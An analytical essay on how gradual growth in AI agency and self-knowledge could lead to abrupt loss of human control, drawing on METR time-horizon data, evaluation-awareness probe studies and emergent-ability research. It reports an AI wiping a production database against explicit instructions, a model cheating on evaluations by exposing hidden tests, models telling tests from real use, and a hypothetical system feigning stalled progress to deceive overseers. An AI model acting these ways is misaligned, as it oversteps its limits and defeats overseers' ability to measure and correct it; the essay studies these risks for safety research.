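# How gradual changes in AI systems could lead to a sudden loss of control

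## Gradual properties and abrupt outcomes

AI systems have gained skill, independence and knowledge of their own situation over several years, mostly in small steps. Researchers who study the risks disagree about whether the consequences must also be gradual, and in particular whether people would lose control of such systems slowly and visibly or all at once. The disagreement is partly about AI and partly about the more general question of how gradual changes can have abrupt effects.

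Nuclear fission shows how a small change in one quantity can lead to a very different outcome. Each uranium atom that splits releases neutrons, and some of those split further atoms. The neutron multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the generation before, so N neutrons become N × k^g after g generations. If a reaction starts with 1,000 neutrons and k is 0.99, the expected number left after 1,000 generations is about 0.04, and the reaction has died out. If k is 1.01, the expected number is about 21 million and growing. Adding a little uranium to a pile can move k from just below one to just above it, which changes how the pile behaves even though the individual collisions are the same as before. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a page in the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone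 Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses this example to answer people who find the smooth curves of AI progress reassuring.

A graded property is a feature that a system can have to any degree, such as skill. A response curve describes how an outcome depends on a graded property. A threshold is a value of the property around which the outcome changes far more than it does elsewhere. The transition width is the increase in the property, or the time, needed for the outcome's probability to rise from 10% to 90%.

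A common response curve is the logistic function, P(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−s(x − x₀))), where x is the property, x₀ the threshold and s the steepness. P rises from 10% at x₀ − (ln 9)/s to 90% at x₀ + (ln 9)/s, so the transition width is 2(ln 9)/s, or about 4.4/s. If the property rises by v units a year, the transition lasts about 4.4/(s × v) years. This duration depends on the product of s and v, so a gentle curve can give as brief a transition as a steep one if the property rises proportionally faster.

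### Four routes to an abrupt outcome

An outcome can change abruptly because the property itself jumps. For example, someone might find a new algorithm that makes the next system far more skilled than the last, with no system of intermediate skill between them. *Continuity Assumptions*, an essay on why AI safety researchers disagree, compares this to the Heaviside step function, which goes from zero to one without passing through the values in between.

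When an outcome responds smoothly but steeply to a steadily rising property, coarse measurements make the change look like a sudden jump. Fine enough measurements would show the intermediate values. Systems with intermediate outcomes exist, or could exist, though there may be few of them and they may not last long.

In a bifurcation, a small change in a parameter creates or destroys a stable state of a system. In a nuclear pile, the state with no chain reaction is stable while k, the average number of neutrons each neutron produces in the next generation, is below 1, because any reaction that stray neutrons start dies out. Above 1, that state is unstable, and a reaction grows without any further push. The change looks sharper the longer one waits. Over 10 generations, k must rise from about 0.79 to 1.26 to turn a tenfold decline into tenfold growth, but over 1,000 generations a rise from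 about 0.998 to 1.002 is enough. A commenter on *Continuity Assumptions* makes the general point that the long-run outcome of a completely continuous system can be discontinuous in one of its parameters. The commenter thinks this is likely for capacities such as self-awareness and self-improvement, but gives no evidence. Some bifurcations are also hard to undo. For example, if a person slowly stands up in a canoe, it will capsize at some height, and sitting down again does not right it.

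The last route is a yes-or-no decision based on a graded estimate. A commander who attacks only when the odds of success are better than even will hold back at 49% and attack at 51%. The jump from no attack to attack is real, but it comes from the commander's choice, since the odds rose by only two percentage points.

Much of the older argument about sudden AI progress concerned jumps in the properties of AI systems. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by AI Impacts, a research project on how AI progresses, gives the usual measure of these jumps. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the range of human ability.) A discontinuity occurs when one advance pushes a metric substantially above its trend, and its size is the number of years the same improvement would have taken at the past rate of progress. Computer chess ratings had a discontinuity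 of slightly more than five years in 2007. Discontinuities of more than about ten years appear to be rare. AI Impacts had verified around five across all technologies, including nuclear weapons. It found no convincing reason to expect AI to be an exception, though it treats the question as open.

That is useful evidence about jumps, but not about the other three routes. Suppose an experimenter raises k by 0.01 a day, from 0.95 to 1.05. Each day brings one day's progress, so the discontinuity in k is zero throughout, including on the day the pile begins to sustain its own reaction.

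One could also apply the same measure to the outcome, which AI Impacts discusses as "payoff thresholds". Boats may improve continuously, for example, but each one either reaches the next island or falls short. AI Impacts' main argument against such jumps is that if guns became a hundred times more useful at just over 500 metres per second, makers would spend on reaching that speed until the faster gun cost nearly a hundred times as much. Muzzle speed might then jump without a jump in value for money. AI Impacts calls this argument theoretical. It also requires buyers who want the outcome and can see the threshold coming, and hardly anyone wants to lose control of AI.

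The same page also answers the idea that AI might suddenly become much more valuable when it overtakes humans, and this second reply applies more widely. People differ in skill, and the gap between people and machines varies by task, so AI would not overtake humans at a single point. Many small thresholds at different levels add up to a gradual increase. Anyone arguing for an abrupt outcome has to explain why the thresholds would coincide, or why one of them matters more than the rest.

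The chief evidence that intelligence itself has thresholds comes from human evolution. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* points out that a human brain is three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's but otherwise much like it, that brains in the human lineage grew gradually, and that only humans have been to the moon. AI Impacts objects that evolution was not selecting for moon landings, so poor early performance at such tasks proves little, and that the human advantage may lie more in groups and language than in individual brains. The fossil record is consistent with both readings. It shows that a gradual change in brains preceded an enormous change in results, but not where a threshold lies, and the supplement acknowledges that nobody knows how near AI is to one.

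### Sudden by which clock

Whether a transition counts as sudden depends on what it is compared with, and three comparisons matter for AI. The first is with the rate of past progress, which the measure of discontinuity uses. The second is with the time between model releases. Outsiders mostly see new abilities when a company publishes a new model, so a transition shorter than that interval looks to them like a jump. The third is with the time people need to notice a problem, agree on a remedy and carry it out.

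The same transition can be abrupt by one clock and gradual by another. If the logistic curve above has a steepness of 10 and the property rises by one unit a year (both numbers are invented), the transition lasts 0.44 years, or 23 weeks. By the first clock nothing unusual happens, since the property stays on its trend. If a company releases a model every eight weeks, two or three models fall inside the transition, and an attentive tester could see it happening. If a new safety rule takes a year to pass, the transition ends before the rule exists. If progress were four times as fast, the transition would last less than six weeks and could fall entirely between two releases.

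The third clock, which measures how quickly people can respond, matters most in practice. One commenter on *Continuity Assumptions* argues that a continuous change is effectively discontinuous if it finishes before the responder can complete an OODA loop, the military term for a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Governments take a long time to complete this cycle. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI changes rapidly but evidence about new risks emerges slowly, so policymakers must either act on little evidence or leave society exposed while they wait for more.

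Continuous change can still be fast. The face of Mount Everest is continuous, with every point barely higher than the point a millimetre away, but it is also very steep. Exponential growth is continuous in the same way and can also become very fast. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* describes a colony of bacteria that doubles every hour. The colony takes a day or two to become visible and then covers the dish within hours, although its growth rate never changed. In debates about "takeoff", the passage from roughly human-level AI to something far beyond it, writers long used "slow" to mean "smooth". *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* objects that a smooth takeoff could well take less calendar time than an abrupt one, because smooth progress may produce strong systems earlier, and those can help to build the next ones.

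Whether progress looks gradual or abrupt also depends on the horizontal axis, so calling it continuous means little without specifying both axes. An ability that leaps up within one training run may have risen gradually when plotted against the effort spent on learning. If AI systems began to improve themselves on a fixed stock of computers, a plot of ability against computing power would show a vertical line, while a plot against time would show a slope.

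### What could be lost, and when

Arguments about losing control of AI often involve two properties that come in degrees, agency and situational awareness. Agency is the degree to which a system pursues goals over many steps and adapts when obstructed. A program that works for hours on a piece of software and finds another way when a tool fails has more agency than a chatbot that answers one question. Situational awareness, or self-knowledge, is a system's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances. It includes evaluation awareness, the ability to tell a test from real use. None of these terms implies consciousness. The opposing factor, oversight, also comes in degrees. It is the human and automated work of noticing and correcting what AI systems do wrong.

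Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their wishes. Published definitions vary in strictness. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) requires only that developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) uses the much stricter definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, under which "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible". By the first definition, loss of control has arguably happened already. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the safety organisation Apollo Research, mention a coding system that wiped a company's production database after explicit instructions to change nothing.

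Stix and colleagues respond by sorting outcomes into three grades. A Deviation causes some harm and is fairly easy to contain. Bounded loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. Strict loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, as in human extinction. The grades depend on severity, which is how many people suffer and how badly, and persistence, which is how hard it is to interrupt the harm. The team drew 40 scenarios from 130 works, but only 12 were concrete enough for a dollar estimate, which shows how little of the literature describes an outcome in any detail. The estimates ranged from about $30 billion to $550 trillion, all above the threshold of roughly $1.4 billion between Deviation and Bounded loss of control. The team's chart is less informative than its two axes suggest, because they used the same dollar estimate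 for both severity and persistence.

If loss of control has degrees, it need not be abrupt. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes both AI systems actively undermining control and people passively ceding it, and the second could take decades. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) contrasts an older view, in which a capable system is either under human control or not, with one in which loss accumulates through drift and dependency. Even a gradual loss, however, may include a point at which correction goes from difficult to impossible. Here, an outcome is abrupt if that change happens quickly, however long it took to reach that point.

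The same point defines the first critical try, which is the first occasion on which a failure of alignment could not be corrected afterwards. Alignment is the match between what an AI system aims at and what its developers intended. Joe Carlsmith, in *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, ties the first critical try to decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to take over if one tries. Once AI systems have this advantage, safety depends on what they choose to do, whereas before it depended at least partly on what they were unable to do. Carlsmith adds that people may not know when this happens, and that several systems might hold the advantage together even if none holds it alone. He also thinks it is worth trying to ensure that no single system ever holds it.

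### Why continuity might help

Continuity could be reassuring because it implies intermediate systems. *Continuity Assumptions* lists some: moderately strong systems that still make bad plans for taking over, systems that reason generally but within tight limits, and systems that have begun to deceive but do it badly. Developers can experiment on these. They can also try to align a system about as capable as themselves and use it to help keep its successors aligned. The essay gives the example of a developer who tests a model throughout training on "tripwire" tasks that call for deception. If the skill grows continuously, the model does not go from deceiving badly to deceiving dangerously well in a single training step, so the developer can see the score rise and stop. Outside the lab, a "warning shot", meaning a harmful but recoverable failure that reveals a larger danger, would serve the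 same purpose. Carlsmith similarly observes that the moon landing succeeded on the first attempt because engineers had learned enough in settings where failure was tolerable.

The essay says that continuity does not imply safety, and commenters question how much it helps. One critic imagines an algorithm that trains from nothing to the level of a preschool child in one day and to superintelligence the next. This progress is continuous but seems to offer none of the benefits the essay lists. The author replies that developers still choose whether to continue training, so fast and sensible oversight could halt the run at about human level. Another commenter asks how developers would recognise that level if the system had reason to pretend it had stopped improving. The author's reply holds only if developers are already monitoring the system with instruments it cannot fool.

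Gradual change is therefore reassuring only if the intermediate systems are around long enough for people to study them, their faults are visible, and the lessons from those faults still apply to systems that could take over. Commenters on *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* disagree about the last condition. Six mechanisms could cause these conditions to fail even if agency, self-knowledge and skill rise smoothly.

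| Mechanism | Graded input | Abrupt output | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that need every step and every skill | Reliability at each step; level of the weakest skill | Completion of a long, dangerous task | Steep response |
| Contests of relative strength | Strength of AI systems relative to their opponents | Who wins | Steep response |
| Race between capability and oversight | Lead of oversight over capability | Whether people catch harmful acts in time | Steep response |
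| An AI system's choice to act | Its estimate of its chances | Open resistance in place of compliance | Decision |
| Percolation | Density of links between AI systems | One connected group that spans most of them | Bifurcation |
| Feedback | Reproduction number: new units that each existing unit gives rise to | Growth that sustains itself | Bifurcation |

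## How smoothly agency and self-knowledge have risen so far

Every mechanism in the table assumes that something changes gradually. A fairly long record supports this assumption for agency, at least on tasks that a computer can grade. The record for self-knowledge is short, and the studies contradict each other.

### Agency and the length of tasks

Nobody measures agency directly. The closest long-running series comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. As its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR times skilled people on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then has each AI system attempt every task six times and fits a logistic curve that relates the system's chance of success to the time people needed. The 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve gives the system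 a 50% chance of success. It measures how hard the tasks are rather than how long AI systems take, since they usually finish several times faster than people do.

Horizons have grown roughly exponentially. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, a table from January 2026, lists horizons of 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4 (March 2023), 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 320 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. METR later fixed an error that had raised the recent values by up to 20%. The horizon doubled almost six times in the 29 months from GPT-4 to GPT-5, or about once every five months. For models released up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential curve fit the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola.

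Growth has also sped up. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, put the doubling time since 2019 at about seven months and suggested that growth might have quickened in 2024. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* says that only six models supported this suggestion at the time, and puts the doubling time of newer models at about three and a half months. That is roughly a tenfold rise each year, compared with 3.3-fold before. Poleg's chart in *Old/New* uses METR's fits, which give doubling times of about 188 days for the whole period and 129 days since 2023. METR's January table gives 89 days since 2024. These periods overlap, and the shorter ones contain fewer models, so the date of the change is uncertain.

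A steeper trend is still gradual, but it shortens every transition that depends on it. Suppose some outcome goes from 10% to 90% likely over two doublings of the time horizon. This would take 14 months at the old rate and about six months at a doubling time of 89 days.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, a broader measure, shows a similar pattern. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines scores on many standard tests into one number. GPT-4 scores 125.8, OpenAI's o1 (December 2024) 142.3, GPT-5 150 and GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) 167. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the best score rose by around 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. The rate has stayed close to that in Epoch AI's later figures.

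Data from inside Anthropic suggest a further acceleration. METR studied the company's internal research over 11 weeks in 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, its models have improved since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). This estimate is hard for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible readings.

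Even if the 1.9-fold speedup is real, a year at that rate puts the index about 0.9 years ahead of its earlier trend. That lead built up over several models, so it is not a large discontinuity in AI Impacts' sense.

Outsiders could still have mistaken this acceleration for a jump. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could have seen a steady rate of progress except for one step up at Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Adding the internal models shows a general acceleration. How smooth progress looks therefore depends partly on which models a company lets people see.

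### Where the measurements give out

When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The published figure for that model is "at least 16 hours", a lower bound that doesn't show whether the model was on the trend or far above it. A sudden rise in agency during the spring of 2026 would therefore have looked much the same on the chart as a gradual one.

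The values below the ceiling are also less exact than a smooth line would make them appear. METR's tracker lists a horizon of about 137 minutes for GPT-5, while the January table, which is based on a larger set of tasks, lists 214 minutes. The difference is nearly two-thirds of a doubling, or two to three months of progress at recent rates. Poleg's chart also plots only the best result so far at each date. Its line can never fall, and it leaves out every new model that scored below the record, so progress looks smoother than it does in the full set of results.

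Cheating is a newer problem for measuring time horizons. METR (2026) caught GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that would reveal the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer. Its measured time horizon therefore depended heavily on how METR detected and counted these runs. This is a particular problem when time horizon is used to measure agency, because a system that finds a forbidden way around an obstacle is adapting to obstruction, which is half of what agency means here, but a careful scorer would not count the result as a success.

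METR has responded by using other kinds of tasks. In September 2026 it tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including a set of conceptual arguments and a restricted version of a competition to train a small language model quickly (METR, 2026). Two months later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues released a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Some abilities continued to grow exponentially, but the models did worse on tasks that need judgement. For instance, METR asked them to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

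In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam goes further and compares the METR trend with data on how OpenAI's staff use AI in their own research, where the work is messier. From June to October, the length of task that AI could handle there at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly than the METR trend predicts. METR accepts part of this objection. Its own follow-up work found that performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic checks. But the objection is about the height and steepness of the curve, and slower improvement on real work is not evidence of jumps.

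The record supports a smooth rise in one component of agency, the ability to complete well-defined technical tasks that take people up to about 16 hours. METR says that this measure, the time horizon, is not how long a system can act on its own. No comparable series measures the tendency to keep pursuing a goal when people object, which matters more for loss of control.

### Self-knowledge and the size of models

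Research on self-knowledge has focused on evaluation awareness because it is the easiest part to test. Researchers can give a model prompts from tests and prompts from real use and see whether anything in the model separates the two.

A common tool is the linear probe. Each layer of a language model represents text as a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers average the activations separately for test-like prompts and for prompts that resemble real use, then subtract one average from the other. The difference defines a direction, and they score new prompts by how far their activations lie along it. Researchers usually grade a probe by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen prompt of one kind above a randomly chosen prompt of the other. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

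In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) applied this method to models from the Gemma 3, Phi-3, GPT-OSS and LLaMA 3.1 families. The models had from 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The team built a probe for every layer from about 200 contrasting prompts, tested it on 400 others, and kept the best layer of each model. Larger models scored higher, and the team concluded that evaluation awareness follows a power law, d = a × N^b, where d is the distance of the AUROC from 0.5, N is the number of parameters, and a and b are constants. Under such a law, every tenfold increase in size multiplies d by the same factor, so researchers could predict the evaluation awareness of models that have not been built yet.

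The evidence for the formula is thin. The team published a smoothed trend line, but no value for b and no measure of fit. It counted 15 models but listed only ten individual checkpoints for the four families. It left out a fifth family, Qwen 2.5, partly because it was concerned that those models had seen test data in training. The appendix shows that the Qwen models do not follow the trend. Choosing the best layer may also favour large models, which usually have more layers and so more chances to get a high grade by luck.

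A power law in d also cannot continue forever, because d cannot exceed 0.5. If b were 0.2 (an invented value), a model at d = 0.3 would reach that limit after growing about 13-fold. The formula could at best describe the middle of a curve that flattens later.

In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) used much the same probes and the same 400 test prompts on 11 models, including six sizes of Qwen 2.5. Manek also asked each model directly whether a prompt came from a test or from real use. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5.

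| Family | Parameters (billions) | Probe grade (AUROC) | Accuracy when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.711 | 0.560 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.791 | 0.492 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3 | 0.792 | 0.475 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 | 0.690 | 0.590 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14 | 0.754 | 0.615 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32 | 0.730 | 0.588 |
| Gemma 2 | 2 | 0.756 | 0.770 |
| Gemma 2 | 9 | 0.660 | 0.610 |
| Gemma 2 | 27 | 0.586 | 0.507 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 | 0.873 | 0.508 |
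| Llama 3.2 | 3 | 0.694 | 0.515 |

As model size increases, the grade rises, drops and partly recovers in Qwen, while in Gemma 2 it falls. A Llama model with only a billion parameters has the highest grade. With 200 prompts of each kind, a grade near 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.024. The fall from 0.792 to 0.690 in Qwen is therefore too large to be explained by the choice of prompts, but the difference between the two largest Qwen models could be chance. Manek also looked for signs that the models had memorised the test prompts and found none, which weakens the case for leaving Qwen out.

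These results show that evaluation awareness does not rise with size in every model family, but they do not disprove the trend found in other families. Manek tested Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2, while Chaudhary and colleagues tested Gemma 3 and LLaMA 3.1. Manek's largest model has 32 billion parameters, far fewer than leading systems. Whether evaluation awareness rises with size may well depend on a family's training data.

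The basis of this awareness may also change as models get larger. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) asked six models of between 1 and 14 billion parameters whether a prompt came from a test, and why they thought so. A larger model then classified the reasons. In models below 5 billion parameters, over 90% of the reasons concerned surface features, such as a multiple-choice layout or obviously made-up names. That share began to fall at 8 billion parameters and reached about 60% near 12 billion, where about 35% of the reasons concerned the prompt's apparent purpose or a known test that the model recalled.

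A model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, so Singh and Chaudhary also traced which words affected the answer. In the smaller Phi-3 model, 5% of the words and word fragments accounted for about 70% of the effect, compared with about 45% in the larger one. Removing the telltale wording changed the answer in 56% of cases for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, but in only 40.5% for the 12-billion-parameter version.

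A single score for test awareness can hide a change in how models recognize tests. Two models might distinguish tests from real use equally well, one by the layout of the questions and the other by their purpose. Testers can stop the first from recognizing tests by rewriting their prompts. To stop the second, they would have to make the whole situation realistic, which is much harder. If larger models continue to shift from relying on layout to relying on purpose, rewriting prompts could quickly become less useful while the score hardly changes.

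### What a model registers and what it says

A probe shows that a model contains information, but not whether the model uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of AI models, warns that drawing conclusions from the presence of information requires care. In Manek's table, the smallest Llama model had the strongest probe signal, but its own answers were no better than guessing, and 40% of them were unusable.

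In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied whether six models of 7 to 49 billion parameters mention being tested when they aren't asked about it. In every model, a probe separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. They then gave each model 1,000 test prompts three times, and another model judged whether the outputs showed awareness of a test. At least 93.9% of the outputs showed none. Outputs were hardly more likely to show awareness when the probe's signal was stronger, with a correlation below 0.19 in every model and layer.

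When Heidari and colleagues pushed models' activations towards the test-like side of the direction found by the probe, the models' written remarks about tests increased. The largest increase ranged from 0.2 to 1.5 points on a 0-to-3 scale, depending on the model. The direction can therefore influence what a model writes, although it seldom does so visibly in normal use.

They also followed two models through their training. In the larger one, Olmo3-32B, the share of outputs with any sign of awareness was 0.9% after the initial training on raw text, 3.4% after training on example answers, 3.8% after training on human preferences and 6.1% after training in step-by-step reasoning. The internal signal that the probe recovered was already present at the start, strengthened during training on example answers and then stayed almost the same, even as stated awareness grew at the last stage.

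Much larger rises have occurred at the leading companies. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the rate at which an OpenAI model mentioned being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% during one training run, without any increase in the model's size. Heidari and colleagues note that by 2026 an outside evaluator had declined to issue an alignment assessment of an Anthropic model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

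Two percentages are not enough to show whether the rate climbed steadily or jumped in the middle of the run. They also don't show whether the model became better at recognising tests or only more inclined to mention them. A model that learned not to mention tests would score lower even if it recognised them just as well. Probes and remarks cannot establish what a model does with the knowledge, for example whether it behaves better when it detects a test.

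Present evidence suggests that models have self-knowledge to different degrees, but there is no good evidence that it rises smoothly with model size. The measures based on probes, direct questions and spontaneous remarks do not rise and fall together.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

An older dispute bears on both properties. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", skills that seemed to be absent in small language models and to appear abruptly above a certain size. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps often came from the scoring. If a long sum counts as correct only when every digit is right, the score stays near zero and then climbs steeply, even though accuracy on single digits improves steadily. When the scoring gives partial credit, many of these jumps become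 gradual increases.

The argument was influential and is right about many cases, but Schaeffer and colleagues themselves found that some jumps remained under a different measure. The argument also leaves open which measure matters. A person who needs the correct sum gains nothing from a nearly correct one, so the all-or-nothing score may be the one that reflects practical consequences.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that chance in training can also produce jumps. A model's initial parameter values and the order of its training data are random, and a number called the "seed" fixes both. Researchers usually train one model of each size, so they see the result of only one seed. Zhao and colleagues trained 200 small models of each size, using different seeds, to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many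 sizes, the models split into a group that had mostly learned to add longer numbers and a group that had mostly failed, with few in between.

The two groups remained when they replaced the all-or-nothing score with a continuous one, based on the error at the worst point of each answer, to rule out an effect of the scoring. They found the same pattern in a more realistic setting, where they reset the last layer of a Qwen model with half a billion parameters in 80 random ways, then trained each copy further on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test. When the questions made up 5% of the mix, almost every copy scored near zero. At 10%, one group stayed near zero and the other reached at least 25%, the score for guessing among four options, which shows that those copies had relearned the format. Above 20%, all the copies had relearned it.

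The average score across training runs can rise smoothly with model size even when individual models jump from low scores to high ones. Suppose a share p of the runs at a given size succeed, with a typical score of h, and the rest fail, with a typical score of l. The average score is then p × h + (1 − p) × l. If h is 90%, l is 5%, and p rises from 10% to 90% in steps of ten percentage points as the models grow, the average climbs from 13.5% to 81.5%, by 8.5 points at each step. But a typical model scores either about 5% or about 90%, and the most common score jumps from 5% to 90% once p passes one half.

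A third observer trains only one model of each size. Between the size at which p is 40% and the next, at which it is 50%, this observer has a 30% chance (0.6 × 0.5) of seeing a leap upwards, a 20% chance (0.4 × 0.5) of seeing an equal fall, and a 50% chance of seeing little change. All three observers could graph their results honestly and still disagree about whether the ability emerged suddenly.

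Zhao and colleagues did find some real thresholds. In the addition task, the group of successful runs appeared all at once when the networks reached three layers, long before most runs succeeded. The average score can also jump. In an experiment on English grammar, it rose from near zero to about 80% when a tenth of the training sentences pointed towards the correct rule. The researchers argue that a jump in one series of models is weak evidence about where such a threshold lies.

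Havlík (2025) argues in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* that the dispute over scoring misses the point. Havlík calls abilities emergent because they arise from very many simple parts working together and, as with the weather, nobody can derive them from any one part. Havlík cites an experiment in which changing a single starting value by about 10^-10 affected the trained network as much as drawing all the values afresh. This fits the finding that seeds matter. But Havlík's argument mainly concerns whether one can predict an ability from its parts, which is a separate question from whether the ability arrives abruptly.

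### Smooth averages and single models

The distinction between averages and individual cases also helps explain the record on agency. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to the model's horizon. The model always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A horizon averaged over a hundred tasks, or an index averaged over many tests, can therefore rise gradually while particular skills arrive fairly abruptly. Zhao and colleagues saw something similar in their language models. Across seeds, the general measure of prediction error formed a single smooth cluster, but the test scores did not.

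Random variation between training runs may also explain part of the conflict over self-knowledge. The studies of evaluation awareness used one published model of each size, so their results don't separate the effect of size from chance differences between training runs. Training each size many times might remove some of the zigzag in the Qwen results, or show that the smooth rise in the other families was due to chance.

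No one knows how far this carries over to the largest systems. Zhao and colleagues worked with small models, or with partly reset ones, because training many large models is too expensive. That expense is also a problem for developers who rely on intermediate systems for warning. If 30% of training runs at some size would produce a dangerous skill, a developer who trains one model has a 70% chance of not finding it, and may conclude that systems of that size are safe. Even with five separate runs, there is about a 17% chance that none would have the skill.

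## Tasks that need every step and every skill

Many practical tasks resemble the long sums in the dispute over emergent abilities, where one wrong digit makes the whole answer wrong. A program with one missing part may not run, and an attack on a computer network fails if any essential step fails. Small improvements at each step could therefore take a system from almost never finishing such a task to almost always finishing it.

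### How small errors compound

Suppose a task has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p whatever happened before, and a single failure ruins the task. The chance of completing the task is p^n. The success rate falls to s at the length H where p^H = s, so H = ln s / ln p.

| Reliability of each step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 90% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 10 |
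| 99.9% | 693 | 105 |

An increase in the reliability of each step from 99% to 99.9% would hardly show on a test of single steps, but it raises the chance of completing a 500-step task from 0.7% to 61%. The transition from likely failure to likely success also looks narrower for longer tasks. The chance of completing a 100-step task goes from 10% to 90% as the reliability of each step rises from 97.7% to 99.9%. For a 1,000-step task, the same change requires a rise from only 99.77% to 99.99%.

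In calendar time, however, longer tasks need not have shorter transitions. When p is close to 1, ln p is almost exactly minus the error rate, so the chance of success depends on the expected number of errors, n × (1 − p). Success rises from 10% to 90% as this number falls from 2.3 to about 0.105, a 22-fold drop that takes about four and a half halvings of the error rate, whatever the length of the task. Each halving doubles the length of task a system can complete at a given success rate. If the number of steps grows in proportion to the time people need, the error rate halves each time METR's time horizon doubles. The transition then lasts about 13 months if the horizon doubles every 89 days, and 31 months at the older rate of seven months. At the faster rate, a task 100 times longer goes through the same 13-month transition about 19 months later.

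Compounding errors alone therefore produce a change that spans several model releases. In practice, the change could be faster or slower, depending on how real failures differ from independent ones.

### Whether steps fail independently

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the formula for H to argue that slowing progress on short tests can hide fast progress on long tasks. For example, as step reliability rises from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92% and 96%, each improvement is smaller than the last, but the length of task that can be completed half the time doubles with each one, from 1 step to 16.

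They then tested whether reliability stays constant during a task. They gave language models both the plan and the necessary facts, so that only the execution could go wrong. Each model received a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn it got one word, looked up the number and added it to a running total. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first step. Yet by turn 15, even the best model, a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters, had less than a 50% chance of having made no errors. With a constant reliability of 99% per step, that would have taken 69 turns.

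To find out why, Sinha and colleagues gave the models made-up records of their own earlier answers, with a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy dropped somewhat even when the record had no errors, so length alone lowered it. It dropped further as the share of errors rose. Sinha and colleagues call this further drop self-conditioning, and suggest that it happens because language models learn to continue a text in the way it has gone so far. Models with more than 200 billion parameters largely avoided the drop caused by length, but not self-conditioning. Qwen3 models that wrote out their reasoning before each answer showed no self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong.

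Self-conditioning doesn't affect a task in which the first error is fatal, because the task has already failed by the time the effect begins. When recovery is possible, self-conditioning makes it less likely, so runs should divide more sharply into those that stay free of errors and those that collapse. Sinha and colleagues looked for this pattern in failed runs from three more realistic tests of AI agents and estimated that it accounted for 20%, 33% and 48% of the failures. They acknowledge that judging individual steps in those tests is subjective.

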